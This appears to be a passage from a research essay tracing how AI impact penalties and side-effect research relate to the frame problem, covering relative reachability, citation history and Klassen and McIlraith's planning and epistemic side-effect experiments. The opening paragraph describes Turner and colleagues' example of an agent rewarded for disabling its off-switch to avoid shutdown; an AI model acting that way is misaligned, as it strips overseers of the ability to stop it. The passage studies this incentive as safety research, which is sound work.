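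Effects that take time are easy to undercount. Turner and colleagues consider an agent that will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. Suppose the only extra reward is 1 for each step the agent stays on. If the agent compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then disabling it, the difference is only 1, whereas comparing it with being shut down gives a difference of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount applied to later rewards. Their experiments used a γ of 0.996, which makes the second difference 250.

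Counting every effect is impossible because, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, everything an agent does or fails to do has some influence on all possible futures. A logical theory avoids this difficulty because whoever wrote its rules has already decided which effects are worth including. The rules cover the lid opening and perhaps a lamp lighting, but not the air that the lid displaces. An agent that learns its own model of the world may have no such limit, so the penalty has to specify which effects count.

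### The choice of features

A penalty that counted changed facts would not work if the facts included Fodor's fridgeons, since switching off his fridge would change one fact about every particle in the universe. Amodei and colleagues give the more ordinary example of a spinning fan, which may count as unchanging or as constantly changing depending on how the designer represents the room and measures distance between states.

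Relative reachability is immune to fridgeons themselves. It counts states, and defining a new property in terms of the fridge doesn't create any new states. But the result still depends on how finely someone divides the states. In the earlier calculation, the vase was intact in half the states, so breaking it cost 0.5β. Here are two other ways to describe the same vase:

- The states distinguish nine places where the intact vase could stand, but only one way for it to be broken. Breaking it makes nine-tenths of the states unreachable and costs 0.9β.
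- The states distinguish one place for the intact vase and nine arrangements of the pieces, which the robot can sweep from one into another. Breaking it makes one-tenth of the states unreachable and costs 0.1β.

With β at 0.5, the robot takes the long path under the first description and breaks the vase under the second. Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting some states more than others and learning the weights from human feedback. This could correct the problem, but it requires information about what people value.

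Armstrong and Levinstein relied on many varied features of the world, including the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io. They argued that these features didn't need precise definitions, since a stock price could be defined as whatever signal comes down a particular wire. They still had to exclude features too closely tied to whether the system was on, such as its own electricity consumption.

Inertia defaults also depend on a choice of features, as Fodor intended to show. If a bad choice leads to a wrong prediction, someone can discover the error by looking into the room, but they can't tell by looking that the designer of an impact penalty gave the vase too little weight.

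### What the papers cite

Four of the main papers on side effects and impact penalties differ in which of the older works they cite:

| Paper | McCarthy and Hayes | Reiter | Weld and Etzioni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | yes | no | yes |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2018 | yes | no | no |
| Turner and colleagues, 2019 | no | no | no |
| Krakovna and colleagues, 2020 | yes | no | no |

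The references to McCarthy and Hayes are brief. Amodei and colleagues mention them in a footnote, and the 2018 paper does so in one sentence. The 2020 paper gives the most detail, explaining that the frame problem requires specifying everything an action does not change, and that the side effects problem similarly requires considering everything the agent should not affect. This compares the two problems, but none of these papers presents its penalty as an adaptation of an inertia default.

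Krakovna and colleagues also thanked Murray Shanahan, an expert on the frame problem, for comments on drafts of the 2018 paper, but they didn't specify in the acknowledgement what he contributed.

Weld and Etzioni's instructions from 1994 are a better candidate for a forerunner. Their "restore" instruction expresses a preference about outcomes, and it compares the state at the end of a plan with the state at the start, as a penalty with the starting-state baseline does. Even so, Amodei and colleagues cite Weld and Etzioni in a list of earlier calls for work on safety, separately from the discussion of side effects.

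The record contains evidence that several of these researchers knew of the frame problem and saw a resemblance, but none that inertia defaults led anyone to impact penalties.

### From Reiter to side effects in planning

The clearest personal connection is McIlraith, who was Reiter's doctoral student and later co-wrote several papers on side effects. One of them, *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022), studies planners that use STRIPS operators. These planners predict the results of actions using the "frame assumption" that facts an operator doesn't mention persist. A separate penalty makes them prefer some plans to others.

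Klassen and colleagues' simplest method counts the fluents that a plan changes but the goal doesn't require it to change. Once the planner has reached its goal, it must check every fluent the goal doesn't mention, and each changed one adds a penalty of 1. The plan with the lowest total penalty therefore has the fewest side effects. This method compares the world with its starting state. Amodei and colleagues had called that comparison "very naive" because it would make an agent resist changes made by others. Klassen and colleagues reply that the objection has less force in classical planning, which normally assumes that nobody else acts.

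They then considered what a plan does to others who act afterwards. A tall robot that puts something on a high shelf can still reach it, but a shorter agent can't, so preserving the robot's own abilities is not enough. They therefore counted two further kinds of side effect:

- A *goal side effect* occurs when another agent could have reached some goal before the plan but can't afterwards.
- A *policy side effect* occurs when the other agent's existing way of reaching the goal no longer works, even if another way does.

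In one test, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain, but neither can enter an oily square. The truck can clean up to three squares. An ordinary plan changed 17 fluents unnecessarily and blocked all three of the animals' goals. The plan that minimised changed fluents changed only 13 unnecessarily but still blocked all three goals. The plan that minimised goal side effects blocked only one goal.

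In another test, minimising changed fluents cut their number from six to two but blocked a goal that was still achievable after the ordinary plan. Both results are good evidence that the number of changed facts is a poor measure of harm to others. The better plans took longer to find. In the truck example, the planner took 38 seconds to minimise goal side effects and half a second to find an ordinary plan.

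The method for policy side effects draws directly on Reiter's work. The program regresses the other agent's goal through the last action of that agent's plan, then the last two, and so on. This gives the conditions under which each remaining part of the plan would still succeed. If the truck leaves any of these conditions true, the animal can carry on from there. Klassen and colleagues credit regression to Richard Waldinger and cite Reiter for the theorem that justifies it.

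This work does descend from research on the frame problem, but that doesn't make inertia defaults the source of impact penalties. Klassen and colleagues write that the penalties of Krakovna, Turner and their co-authors inspired their own work, so the influence ran from impact penalties to planning research. They also call incomplete goals an overlooked topic in classical planning and do not cite Weld and Etzioni, who had written about it. *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* names only two recent studies of side effects that did not use reinforcement learning or similar methods, both by Klassen, McIlraith and their colleagues.

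### Side effects on what people know

Another of McIlraith's papers, *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023), concerns changes to beliefs. In its example, someone secretly eats the cake in the fridge, so another person still expects to have it after dinner. An agent can also cause ignorance by moving things to places others don't know about, or do harm by spreading a true belief, as when it gives away a surprise party.

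They adapted a method that Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022), in *Be Considerate*, had developed for physical side effects. When the robot finishes, it receives an extra reward in proportion to

E[V(h, s)]

where s is the final state, h is what the person has observed, and V is how well the person can expect to do from there. The expectation E allows for the robot's uncertainty about what the person wants. V has to depend on h because someone who did not see the robot move the plates will look for them in the old cupboard.

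They tested this in a simulated kitchen where each action costs 1. The table gives the extra cost to the person after three kinds of robot had used the kitchen.

| What the person does | Robot ignores the person | Robot assumes the person sees everything | Robot allows for what the person has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Looks for the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Looks for the dishes in one cupboard only | never finishes | 0 | 0 |
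| Crosses a wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Passes a cupboard of expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The first two robots knocked over a wet-floor sign and left the cupboard of expired food open. The third went around the sign and shut the cupboard. It also took four extra steps to put the dishes and utensils back where they had been.

The person looking for the dishes is in effect using an inertia default. They conclude that the dishes are still in that cupboard because they have not heard that anyone moved them. The robot keeps that conclusion true by putting the dishes back. Klassen and colleagues do not describe it in these terms. They cite Robert Moore on how actions affect knowledge, and Scherl and Levesque had also built on his work when they extended Reiter's solution to knowledge.

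The experiments are only a demonstration, since the researchers wrote the person's possible behaviour by hand. A false belief affects the extra reward only if it makes the person do worse. Klassen and colleagues note that some people would object to false beliefs even without that effect, and that penalising false beliefs directly would require an explicit model of what the person believes.
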